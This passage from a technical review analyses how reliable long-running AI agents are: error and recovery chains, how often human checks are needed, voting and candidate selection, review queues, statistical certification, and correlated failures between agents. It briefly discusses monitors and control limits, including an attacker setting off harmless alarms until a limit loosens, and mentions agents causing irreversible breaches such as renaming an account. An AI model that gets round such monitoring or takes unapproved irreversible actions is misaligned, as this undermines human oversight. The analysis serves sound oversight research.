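If the agent has changed anything outside itself during the drift, the system refers the case to a person, even when it classifies the change as reversible. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal for future work. Their method also relies on the outside detector, and Kraishan's results suggest that detection is difficult when there is no error message.

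### Measurements for each part of the chain

Researchers could estimate every rate in the chain from a random sample of runs, including successful ones, if annotators marked the steps at which each error began and ended and every irreversible breach. None of these studies did this. The table lists the nearest measurement for each quantity. Its figures come from different agents and tasks, in different units, so they can't simply be entered into one transition matrix.

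| Quantity | Nearest measurement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Liu and colleagues found that 16% to 23% of goals failed their first check after a compaction | A rate per step, and errors that no check would catch |
| Detection rate | Kraishan found that agents flagged 91% of explicit errors and 59% of plausible wrong values | Detection of agents' own errors, and how many steps it takes |
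| Recovery rate | Liu and colleagues found that 70% to 84% of failed goals passed within three further checks | A rate per step, and recovery when nothing tells the agent that it has failed |
| Breach rate | Sah and colleagues found duplicate effects in 53% of trials when agents retried after a lost confirmation | How often such faults occur in ordinary use, and the rates of other irreversible breaches |

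## Calculating how much recovery and checking a task needs

The formulas in the earlier sections calculate the chance of success from error and recovery rates. Someone planning a task can also set a target chance of success and solve for the recovery rate, the interval between checks or the number of votes needed to reach it. No study has measured all the necessary rates for one agent, so the three worked examples below use illustrative values. They are more useful for seeing which requirements can't be met and which assumptions matter than for getting a number to use.

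### Example 1: a recovery rate for 1,000 steps

For the three-state chain with an error rate of q = 0.03 and a breach rate of b = 0.05 to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the hazards over the whole run can add up to at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This allows a long-run hazard of about 0.000105 per step. Setting the approximate hazard qb/(r + b) equal to this and solving for the recovery rate gives r = 14.2. Since r is a probability and can't exceed 1, no recovery rate meets the target. At r = 0.95, the highest rate the chain allows, about 23% of runs survive.

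An agent that makes an error on 3% of its steps makes about 30 errors in a 1,000-step run, so no more than one error in 285 can end in failure if survival is to stay above 90%. But even if every error lasts only one step, one in 20 ends in failure. Survival stays above 90% for 73 steps when the per-step recovery probability r is 0.95, and for 25 steps when r is 0.25.

The error rate or the breach rate has to fall instead. The table gives the value each would need to meet the target if the other stayed the same.

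| Change | With r = 0.25 | With r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the error rate, keeping b = 0.05 | q = 0.0006, or one error in about 1,600 steps | q = 0.0021, or one in about 470 |
| Lower the breach rate, keeping q = 0.03 | b = 0.0010 | b = 0.0035 |

Faster recovery still helps, since it relaxes either requirement by a factor of more than three. But if the task needs a correct result at the end, lowering the error rate is better than lowering the breach rate. With r = 0.25, the lower error rate leaves almost every surviving run clean at step 1,000, while the lower breach rate leaves about 11% of survivors with an error, so only 80% of all runs end clean. A final check could correct some of the rest.

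Lowering the breach rate is probably the easier of the two, because it depends on what the agent can access as well as on the model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents in production or in pilots for *Measuring Agents in Production*. One team's agents investigate system incidents and write bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Other teams let agents write only inside a sandbox, where the work has to pass rule-based checks before it goes further. These restrictions don't make the agent err less often, but they give an error fewer ways to do permanent harm.

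The requirement becomes much stricter if the agent cannot detect some of its errors. Suppose 1% of errors are undetectable and persist until they cause a failure, while the agent corrects all the others instantly. At q = 0.03, undetectable errors arise at a rate of 0.0003 per step, about three times the hazard the target allows, so only about 75% of runs would survive.

### Example 2: an interval between checks

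Suppose that the agent never recovers by itself, but a person or program checks its work every m steps and corrects any error. Assuming no self-recovery is pessimistic, although *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of its agents' steps never recovered after a first error. Let q = 0.01 and b = 0.002, and suppose we want 95% of runs to survive 500 steps. Without checks, 46% do.

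The expected number of failures is roughly the number of errors, times the average number of steps an error lasts, times the breach rate. The run contains about 500 × 0.01 = 5 errors, and the target allows −ln 0.95 = 0.051 failures. An error can therefore last

0.051 / (5 × 0.002) = 5.1 steps

on average. Errors arise at any point between two checks, so if every check is perfect, an error lasts m/2 steps on average. Setting m/2 = 5.1 gives a check about every ten steps, or 50 checks in the run.

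If each check catches an error with probability c, an error gets past (1 − c)/c checks on average before one catches it. Its average duration is then

m/2 + m(1 − c)/c.

For c = 0.5 this is 1.5m, three times as long as before. The interval falls to 3.4 steps, so the run needs a check about every three steps, or 167 in all.

These results assume that errors are rare, so the agent is nearly always clean, and ignore that errors and checks fall on whole steps. Multiplying out the chain step by step shows that slightly longer intervals, of 11 and 4 steps, just meet the target. The calculation also assumes that correcting an error takes no extra steps and never causes a new error.

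The number of checks a run needs grows with the square of its length. Doubling the length doubles the number of errors, so each can last only half as long if the run is to meet the same target. With the same error rates, a 1,000-step run therefore needs a perfect check about every five steps, or 200 checks instead of 50.

The most doubtful assumption is that each check has an independent chance of catching an error that earlier checks missed. Suppose instead that every check catches the same half of errors and misses the rest. A single check still catches half of new errors, but at most 56% of runs survive 500 steps, however often checks run. Agents often accept plausible wrong values from tools, and people may repeatedly overlook the same kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were confident but missed silent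 defects because they ran generic checks. Running those checks twice as often would probably not have helped them much.

Checks after the fact also come too late to prevent a breach that happens in a single step, such as renaming the account in the Alex Turner run. The three-state chain leaves out such breaches. If they were the only way to fail, they would have to occur in fewer than about one in 10,000 steps for the agent to meet the 95% target. An agent that commits them more often needs a person or program to approve risky actions before it takes them.

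### The cheapest interval and the safe one

Some errors waste work without doing lasting harm. For these, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses a result from the theory of checkpointing to find how many steps, m, an agent should take between checks to minimize the total work. The agent saves its state (a checkpoint), takes m steps and has them verified. If the verifier rejects them, the agent returns to the saved state and repeats them.

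Let a check cost as much as w steps. Each attempt costs m + w, and succeeds with probability (1 − q)^m, so the expected cost per useful step is

(1 + w/m) / (1 − q)^m.

Checking too often uses too many steps on checks, and checking too rarely means repeating too much work after a failure. The expected total work is lowest when the interval m is near √(w/q). For q = 0.01 and a check that takes w = 4 steps, this formula gives m = 20, and the exact minimum is at m = 18.

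In Example 2, the checking interval that uses the fewest resources is 18 steps. It would give about 92% survival, even before counting the risk from repeated steps, so it misses the 95% target. This interval depends on q and on the resources each check uses, but not on b, so it would stay at 18 steps if breaches became ten times as likely.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the user's time, including the time to diagnose and redo faulty work, on a 16-step image-editing task. If the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer, the best schedule has the user confirm nearly every step. At 99%, the user confirms only once, at the end. Example 2 has the same error rate, but this task needs far less checking because it is short and the user can always redo faulty work. Even with Example 2's breach rate, 99.8% of runs would survive 16 steps without a check.

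Checking at fixed intervals also makes no use of signs that a particular step is risky. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at every third, fifth or seventh step with checks triggered by events recognised by a trained detector. On two benchmarks, even the best fixed interval cost substantially more per task. On WebArena, where runs average around ten steps, it was also notably less accurate, perhaps because regular checks often came too early or too late. The intervals in Example 2 are best read as what a run needs when nothing indicates where the errors are.

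### Example 3: voting on every step

Voting is meant to stop an error before it takes effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task into the smallest possible steps and had a language model answer each step several times, in separate calls. An answer wins once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes, L. The system then acts on it and moves to the next step.

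The chance that the right answer wins follows from a symmetry. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other. This is the worst case, because disagreement among wrong votes would make it harder for any of them to win. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains exactly L more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins at the same point. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^L times as likely as its mirror image. Since every winning sequence has one mirror image, the right answer beats the wrong one by the same odds, and its chance of winning is

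1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^L).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the odds that the right answer wins a step are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. A task of N steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every step, so its chance of success is the probability of winning one step, raised to the power N.

To find the lead that a task needs, let t be the target. The expected number of wrong decisions is about N × ((1 − p)/p)^L, and it can be at most −ln t. Solving for L gives

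L ≥ ln(N / −ln t) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

Task length appears only inside a logarithm, so the required lead grows very slowly as tasks get longer. At p = 0.99, increasing the lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long. The table gives the lead required for a 95% chance of completing every step correctly.

| Chance that a vote is right | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
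| 0.6 | 25 | 42 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The number of votes needed is also modest if the model is usually right. Each vote adds 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead on average, so reaching a lead of L takes about L/(2p − 1) votes. A million-step task needs about four votes per step at p = 0.99, but about 210 at p = 0.6.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three. The system made every move correctly. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could follow a known procedure for that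 many moves.

### What voting requires

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each call needed only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Few long tasks are this easy to divide. In debugging, for example, the next repair may depend on something the agent noticed hours earlier, and part of the work is deciding what the steps should be. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good division automatically.

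Voting quickly becomes impractical as steps get larger, because votes count together only if they match exactly. If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99, it gets a block of 1,000 moves entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. By the paper's cost formula, voting on such blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

The right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. A task with a million steps can fail because of one such step.

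Finally, the votes' errors need to be independent. In a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which removed some of these shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The problem would be worse for an ordinary agent, because every vote would be based on the same history. If that history implied that Alex Turner had received the message, most votes might be to keep waiting.

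### Choosing among candidate actions

Exact matching rules out voting for many physical actions, since two good ways to move a robot arm rarely have the same coordinates. Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVerify*, instead had a model propose K candidate actions and then choose one of them. If each candidate is good with probability p, independently of the others, at least one is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Let σ be the chance that the model picks a good candidate when there is one. The chance of a good action is then

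σ × (1 − (1 − p)^K).

Picking at random gives exactly p, however many candidates there are, so the whole gain comes from choosing well.

Unlike voting, this method can work when most candidates are bad. With p = 0.3 and five candidates, at least one is good 83% of the time. However, reliability can never exceed σ, so extra candidates cannot compensate for a poor judge. For 90% success over 1,000 decisions, σ would have to be at least 0.9999. With voting, a larger lead brings reliability as close to certainty as a task requires, provided that the mistakes are independent.

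RoboVerify uses five candidates per decision, which the same model judges using distances and positions that ordinary code computes from camera measurements. The test set contained 520 episodes in which a language-model agent took over from a simpler robot controller that had failed or was about to. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model, completed the interrupted subgoal in 19.8% of episodes with one candidate per decision and 46.0% with RoboVerify. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% with one candidate.

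An ablation on 120 episodes agreed with the formula. A random choice among the candidates succeeded 20.0% of the time, close to the 17.5% for a single candidate. Choosing without the computed measurements raised success to 32.5%, and the full method reached 44.2%.

Fitting p^N to two of the three groups of episodes gives a reliability of 0.943 per round of observing, deciding and acting with one candidate, and 0.983 with RoboVerify. Over 20 rounds, these reliabilities give success rates of 31% and 71%. Over 100 rounds, even the higher one gives only 18%. If candidates were independent, five of them would almost always include a good one at p = 0.943, so σ would be about 0.983 and more candidates would not help. In practice, candidates from one model probably share some mistakes, and the fit cannot distinguish these from bad choices between candidates. It also infers the reliability of a round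 from final outcomes, assuming that rounds are independent.

### When reviewers are scarce

The check-interval calculation assumes that a reviewer is available whenever a check is due. At five minutes per check, the 50 checks in Example 2 would take a reviewer more than four hours, and the 167 imperfect checks would take nearly 14. Delay also matters if the agent keeps working while it waits. The target was for errors to last no more than 5.1 steps on average. If each review takes effect three steps late, the interval has to shrink from ten steps to about four. If the delay is more than five steps, no interval meets the target. An agent that pauses for each review avoids this risk but takes longer to finish.

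Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model human review as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the system sends those above a threshold to a fixed team of reviewers. The AI's reliability switches between better and worse periods. Wang and Rachev show that the cost-minimising threshold rises as the backlog grows, so reviewers see fewer moderately risky tasks when they are busy. The threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, as long as the added cost of its errors outweighs the added cost of congestion.

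In their model, a safety rule can set the minimum share of tasks that people must review in each kind of period. If the rule requires more reviews on average than the team can handle, no policy can both obey it and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

Their simulation has ten tasks a minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 a minute, for a capacity of six. (The paper gives 7.5, apparently a multiplication error.) The AI is in a worse period 20% of the time. If the safety rule requires review of half the tasks in better periods and 90% in worse ones, the team must review 5.8 tasks a minute on average, just within its capacity. But a worse period lasts five minutes on average and requires nine reviews a minute, so each one adds about 15 tasks to the backlog. If worse periods took up 30% of the time, the average would be 6.2 reviews a minute and the backlog would grow by about 12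 tasks an hour. With a capacity of 7.5, both cases would have looked safe.

In the simulation, the best policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. Most of that saving came from responding to the backlog, since a policy that did so but ignored changes in reliability cost only 4% more than the best one. But it let through nearly twice as many severe errors, 4.7% against 2.5%. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers make no mistakes and never tire, so a real team would reach its limit sooner.

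### Two agents with the same accuracy

How much review an agent needs also depends on whether its mistakes can be recognised. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a human reviewer would take over the cases with confidence below a threshold. If reviewers see a share e of the cases, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

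(1 − e) × a + e × a_h,

where a is the accuracy of the verdicts that nobody reviews and a_h is the reviewers' success rate.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

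These percentages include a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold to reach 81% on half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. If cases had been sent to reviewers at random, either system would have needed about 48% of them reviewed to reach 81%. Choosing cases by stated confidence therefore reduced the review work by a fifth for GPT-5.4 and almost two fifths for Sonnet 5. Comparing systems at a single target can exaggerate or hide such differences, because some systems use only a few distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and met the target only when every case was sent to a person.

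Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which also means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. They calculate that, to meet the target, Sonnet 5 would need reviewers who are right at least 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%. The study covers one review at the end of each case. Checks during a run change what the agent does next, so recorded runs are not enough to evaluate them. The whole setup has to be run again under each policy or in a simulation.

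### Checking in practice

Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents, covering 86 systems in production or pilots. Of the 60 systems with data on run length, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating these percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have become much more capable since then, so they may now run longer without intervention.

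The agreement with the ten-step interval in Example 2 is a coincidence, since the rates there are invented. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed attributed their limits to problem complexity, unpredictable planning and the time extra steps take. READY comes closer to a calculated requirement, but it lets the deploying organisation choose the target, and it estimates reliability directly from test cases, without a model of errors and recovery over steps. It remains unclear whether any standard, law or developer's policy uses such a model to set a recovery rate or a check interval.

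## Whether tests can certify the required reliability

A target such as "at most one failed run in 1,000" is useful only if someone can check whether an agent meets it. The most direct way is to run the agent many times and count its failures, which needs no model of errors and recovery. If the agent fails each run with probability f and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. For f = 0.001, this falls to 5% at

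n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If 2,995 runs finish without a failure, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free runs needed is three divided by the target rate. With one failure, the required number of runs rises to about 4,740, and with two it rises to about 6,300.

An agent is likely to pass only if it is considerably more reliable than the target. One that fails once in 2,000 runs meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance.

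Some fields set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without such an error.

The runs also have to cover enough different tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest, so its true failure rate is ten times the limit. If a tester picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 37% chance that all 3,000 runs succeed. If the tester instead picked 3,000 different tasks at random and ran each once, that chance would be practically zero.

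The checker also has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, 2,995 runs with no recorded failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 500.

### Ending a test early

In a sequential test, the tester updates the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, the agent satisfies its contract in either 85% or 95% of sessions. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 95% by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure divides it by three. The tester certifies the agent when the ratio reaches 20, which limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 5%. Twenty-seven consecutive successes are enough, and each failure cancels about ten successes.

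A sequential test needs about 58 sessions on average to reach a decision on an agent whose true success rate is 95%. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare this with 184 sessions for a fixed-size test, but that test estimates any success rate to within 10 percentage points, using a formula that allows for the worst case. A fixed-size test designed only to tell 85% from 95%, with a 5% chance of either mistake, needs about 95 sessions. Sequential testing therefore saves about 40% of the sessions rather than two thirds.

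The paper's other comparison is more misleading. It compares about 300 sessions with 18,445 for an accuracy of one percentage point, but its formula gives 300 only for a flawless agent tested against a 99% threshold. Distinguishing 86% reliability from 85% would take about 7,500 sessions.

Sequential testing doesn't reduce the 2,995 runs either. Against a 99.9% reliability threshold, each successful run multiplies the likelihood ratio by at most 1/0.999, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes at least 2,995 successful runs.

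### Stopping when the figures look good

Sequential tests allow early stopping because their decision rules account for it. A test designed for a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if the team stops as soon as the results look good. Suppose a team requires 14 consecutive sessions without a failure. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time passes with probability 0.8^14, or 4.4%. But if the team keeps testing until it sees a streak of 14 successes, the same agent has a 60% chance of passing within 100 sessions, and it is certain to pass eventually if testing continues.

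Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate that remains valid however often a team looks at the results. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each success, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were the threshold p₀. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each session multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the agent's chance of success never exceeds p₀, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit under any stopping rule. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most one in 20, because a higher chance would let the gambler profit on average by stopping there. The team can therefore certify the agent as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

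Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated agents exactly at a threshold of 80%, and the method wrongly certified at most 4.7% of them with any of the six bet sizes tested. They conclude that a poorly chosen bet slows certification by a factor of 28, from about 15 sessions to 404. Those times come from the simulated agents that should not have passed, so they don't show how quickly a good agent would pass. The bet with the shortest time loses 99% of the money at each failure. An agent with a 90% success rate would pass under that bet only about a quarter of the time, while under a bet half as large it would need about 80 sessions on average.

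The certificate also never expires. In one check by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a simulated agent earned the certificate at session 14 and kept it through the 340 consecutive failures they then imposed. The statistics are sound, because reaching 20 units is evidence that the success rate was above the threshold at some point. But someone deciding whether to keep using an agent needs to know its current success rate, which requires a separate test for deterioration.

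### The Contracts requirement

Bhardwaj defines reliability for a whole session of T steps. Let H(t) and S(t) be the shares of the contract's hard and soft rules that the agent obeys at step t. If the session starts in a permitted state, the contract requires that

P(H(t) = 1 at every step t) ≥ p,

P(whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p.

In words, the agent has to obey every hard rule throughout the session with probability at least p. It also has to repair every excessive breach of the soft rules within k steps, again with probability at least p. A breach is excessive if the share of soft rules broken is above the tolerance δ. Neither condition uses the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck drift rule.

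Bhardwaj suggests p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, and gives δ = 0.1 and k = 3 as an example. For a 1,000-step session, the hard condition then allows a hazard of about one in 100,000 per step. To meet the soft condition in a session where excessive breaches begin 30 times, the agent must repair each one within three steps with probability 0.9997. If the chance of recovery is the same at every step, it has to be 0.93.

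The soft condition tolerates some persistent misbehaviour. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, an agent could break the same rule at every step. With k = 3, it could also break all ten for three steps, comply for one and repeat the cycle, which would put it in breach 75% of the time.

Bhardwaj describes recovery as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the decay remains exponential at a slower rate. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99 and repairs 95% of its breaches, its chance of getting through T steps without an unrepaired breach is 0.9995^T. That is about 95% for 100 steps, compared with 37% without recovery, and it falls to 37% at 2,000 steps. The linear formula, 1 − 0.0005T, is only a lower bound on this probability and reaches zero at 2,000 steps.

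Certifying p = 0.99 for the hard rules takes 299 full-length sessions without a breach. In Bhardwaj's main experiment, GPT-5.2 broke no hard rule in 30 sessions under contract. Those sessions would support a p of only about 0.90 even if they were independent, and they may not have been, because they were ten tasks run three times each. Each session was also only six turns long.

The experiment's headline figure of 88% to 100% hard compliance is the average share of hard rules obeyed, not the share of sessions that met the requirement. A session fails the requirement if it has a single hard breach, and Mistral Large 3 scored 88% with an average of 4.2 hard breaches per session.

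*AgentAssay* (2026) links an ordinary pass-or-fail test to the Contracts requirement, but changes the meaning of k from a recovery window to a number of consecutive observations. An agent meets this version if its success rate over k observations exceeds p and its drift stays below δ. Passing is therefore no evidence that the agent repairs soft breaches. The proof sketch also omits drift, and it assumes the success rate over k observations is close to the true rate, which is wrong when k is small. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three sessions, and a single failure lowers its observed success rate to 67%.

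### Do two agents fail independently?

Testing a system of several agents end to end can be expensive. An alternative is to test each agent separately and multiply the success rates, which assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment published in August 2026, with 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The missions included calculating orders, applying refund policies and checking transaction limits. The researchers used ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check whether each agent had obeyed its hard rules.

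The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or one from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | First failed | Second failed | Both failed, when either did | Odds ratio | Second succeeded, when first failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 | 8.0% |
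| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 | 2.8% |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 | 12.7% |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model significantly reduced the association. They found no further statistically significant difference when the vendor was changed too.

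The overlap in the fourth column is misleading because the same-vendor model, Ministral 8B, failed more often, and the first agent did not share many of those failures. This makes the model from a different vendor look more correlated with the first agent than Ministral 8B. Bhardwaj and colleagues had planned to use a measure with the same weakness, and they disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the results. The drop in association between the same model and a different vendor's model was significant on both measures.

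A mistake passed from the first agent to the second could explain some of the association but not all of it, because the same pattern appeared in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output. In one of these experiments, two workers used the same model throughout while a third worker's model changed. The association between those two workers did not change detectably, so differences between batches of runs probably did not cause the main result.

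Much of the association probably comes from differences in mission difficulty, since even the two models from different vendors usually failed together. A frailty model describes the same effect across repeated runs of one agent.

The experiment tested only one replacement model of each kind, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. The replacements differed from the original in ability as well as origin. All three are mid-sized open models, and the overlap may be different for leading models.

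### Chains and backups

Dependence has opposite effects on a chain, where both agents must succeed, and on a backup, where one success is enough. As with two steps of one run, a positive covariance C between the agents' successes adds C to the chance that both succeed. It adds the same amount to the chance that both fail, which is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + C

if the agents succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂.

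In the missions with two copies of one model, C was about 0.216. Multiplying the success rates predicts that both agents succeed in 38% of missions, but both succeeded in 60%, so the product is too pessimistic for this chain. Bhardwaj's original paper claims that the product is too optimistic for agents that share a model, much as Khanal and colleagues did for the steps of a single run. The later paper's proof gets the direction of the error right, but its practical advice still treats multiplication as unsafe for a two-agent chain.

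Assuming that agents fail independently is dangerous when one serves as a backup for another, because it overstates their combined reliability. If these agents had been alternatives and had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded 85% of the time. The actual figure was 64%, only three percentage points higher than for the first agent alone.

A reviewer, like a backup, helps only when it gets right what the first agent got wrong. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. A second copy of the model succeeded in 8% of the missions where the first failed. Ministral 8B succeeded in less than 3%, even though its failures were less strongly associated with the first agent's. Someone choosing a reviewer should therefore measure how often it catches the agent's mistakes, because low correlation is of little use if the reviewer is often wrong. These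 agents were doing their own part of each mission rather than reviewing, so the exact rates may not carry over.

Voting among copies of a model has the same weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a majority vote of three agents that each succeed 61% of the time. If the agents are independent, the vote succeeds 66% of the time. If their outcomes are associated about as strongly as those Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, it might succeed about 63% of the time.

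### Bounds that don't assume independence

If we assume nothing about how agents' failures depend on each other, their individual success rates often don't guarantee that they will ever all succeed on the same mission. For example, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could fail on four separate quarters of the missions, so every mission would have one failure. In general, the chance that m agents all succeed is at least the sum of their success rates minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative.

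Measuring how often agents succeed together gives a better bound. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Agent A's successes then include 46.5% of missions where B also succeeds and 46.5% where C does. These two groups have to fit within A's 60%, so they overlap on at least

46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33%

of missions. All three agents therefore succeed together at least 33% of the time. They cannot do so more than 46.5% of the time, the rate for each pair.

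Bhardwaj and colleagues solve the general problem with a linear program. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program searches every set of probabilities for these patterns that agrees with the measurements, and finds the lowest chance that all four agents succeed. To allow for sampling error, it uses confidence intervals for the measurements, wide enough that all of them contain the true values at once with 95% confidence. The true reliability therefore exceeds the computed minimum, called a certified floor, with at least 95% confidence.

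They applied this to 717 missions with four copies of Mistral Small 24B. From the success rates of single agents and pairs alone, they could certify that all four agents succeed together in at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this floor to 41.16% without any new missions. The observed rate was 53%. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, because with exact measurements the same information would place the rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

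When all the agents have run on the same missions, as here, counting their joint successes directly is better than using the linear program. A standard calculation on the same 717 missions gives a floor of about 50%. The linear program is useful when agents have run together only in smaller groups, but it becomes impractical for large systems because each additional agent doubles the number of patterns.

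### How more data can make a certificate worse

Another approach is to fit a model of the dependence between agents, such as one in which a single hidden factor affects every agent. For the three agents above, such a model predicts that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. But a different pattern of failures gives exactly the same rates for single agents and pairs, even though all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. We can't tell which is correct by measuring only single agents and pairs.

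Suppose the true rate is 33.0%. With few missions, the model's lower confidence limit is well below 39.2% and may also be below the true rate. As data accumulate, the limit rises towards 39.2% and eventually stays above the true rate, because the extra data reduce the sampling error but not the model's 6.2-point error.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both cases 200 times at each of four sample sizes. The table shows how often the model's 95% lower limit was at or below the true rate.

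| Missions | Wrong model | Right model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The linear program's lower bound was at or below the true rate in all 1,600 simulations. It is lower than the model's limit would be, but it doesn't require guessing the pattern of dependence.

The same danger arises when a Markov chain or a success curve predicts reliability beyond the data used to fit it. For the 99% time horizon, more results of the same kind would narrow each curve's confidence interval without showing which curve to trust.

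### Should recovery loosen a limit?

A certificate also assumes that the agent's limits stay the same. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an automatic safety system should only tighten these limits. If it relaxes a limit after repeated alarms, an attacker can trigger harmless alarms until the limit is loose enough for a real attack. They therefore object to contract-style frameworks if "recovery" means relaxing a limit, and propose that it should mean escalating to stricter control.

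The objection doesn't apply to the Contracts framework as Bhardwaj defines it. The framework defines recovery as corrective action after a soft breach, which can range from changing the prompt to reducing the agent's autonomy, calling in a person or ending the session. If no automatic action is available, the monitor reports that recovery has failed and leaves the case to a person or a supervising program. The repeated prompts in the live tests did not change the limits. By default, the software only reports the breach and corrects nothing unless the operator adds recovery actions.

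The objection would apply to contracts that adjust p, δ and k according to the agent's record, which Bhardwaj suggests for future work. Bhardwaj expects such adjustments to give tighter guarantees, but they could also loosen them. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the original definition of recovery in later work.

Limits that can only tighten have a drawback on long runs, because every false alarm leaves the agent more restricted. If 1% of steps cause a false alarm and each one reduces a spending limit by 5%, the limit falls by about 40% over 1,000 steps. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their system always has a permitted action, but stopping the agent counts as one. They leave open whether the agent can keep working safely without being stopped.

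One component of their own design may also favour loose limits. It learns which alarm threshold works best, with a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed anomaly. They describe this as cautious, but those penalties would tend to produce a looser threshold. They have not yet tested the system quantitatively.

### Where a certificate stops applying

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. An agent certified on refunds and transaction limits isn't certified to write software. Even on the same tasks, a larger share of difficult cases would change the failure rate. A model update also ends the certificate, and showing again that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take another 2,995 runs without a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't estimate how quickly reliability changes as conditions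 diverge from the test.

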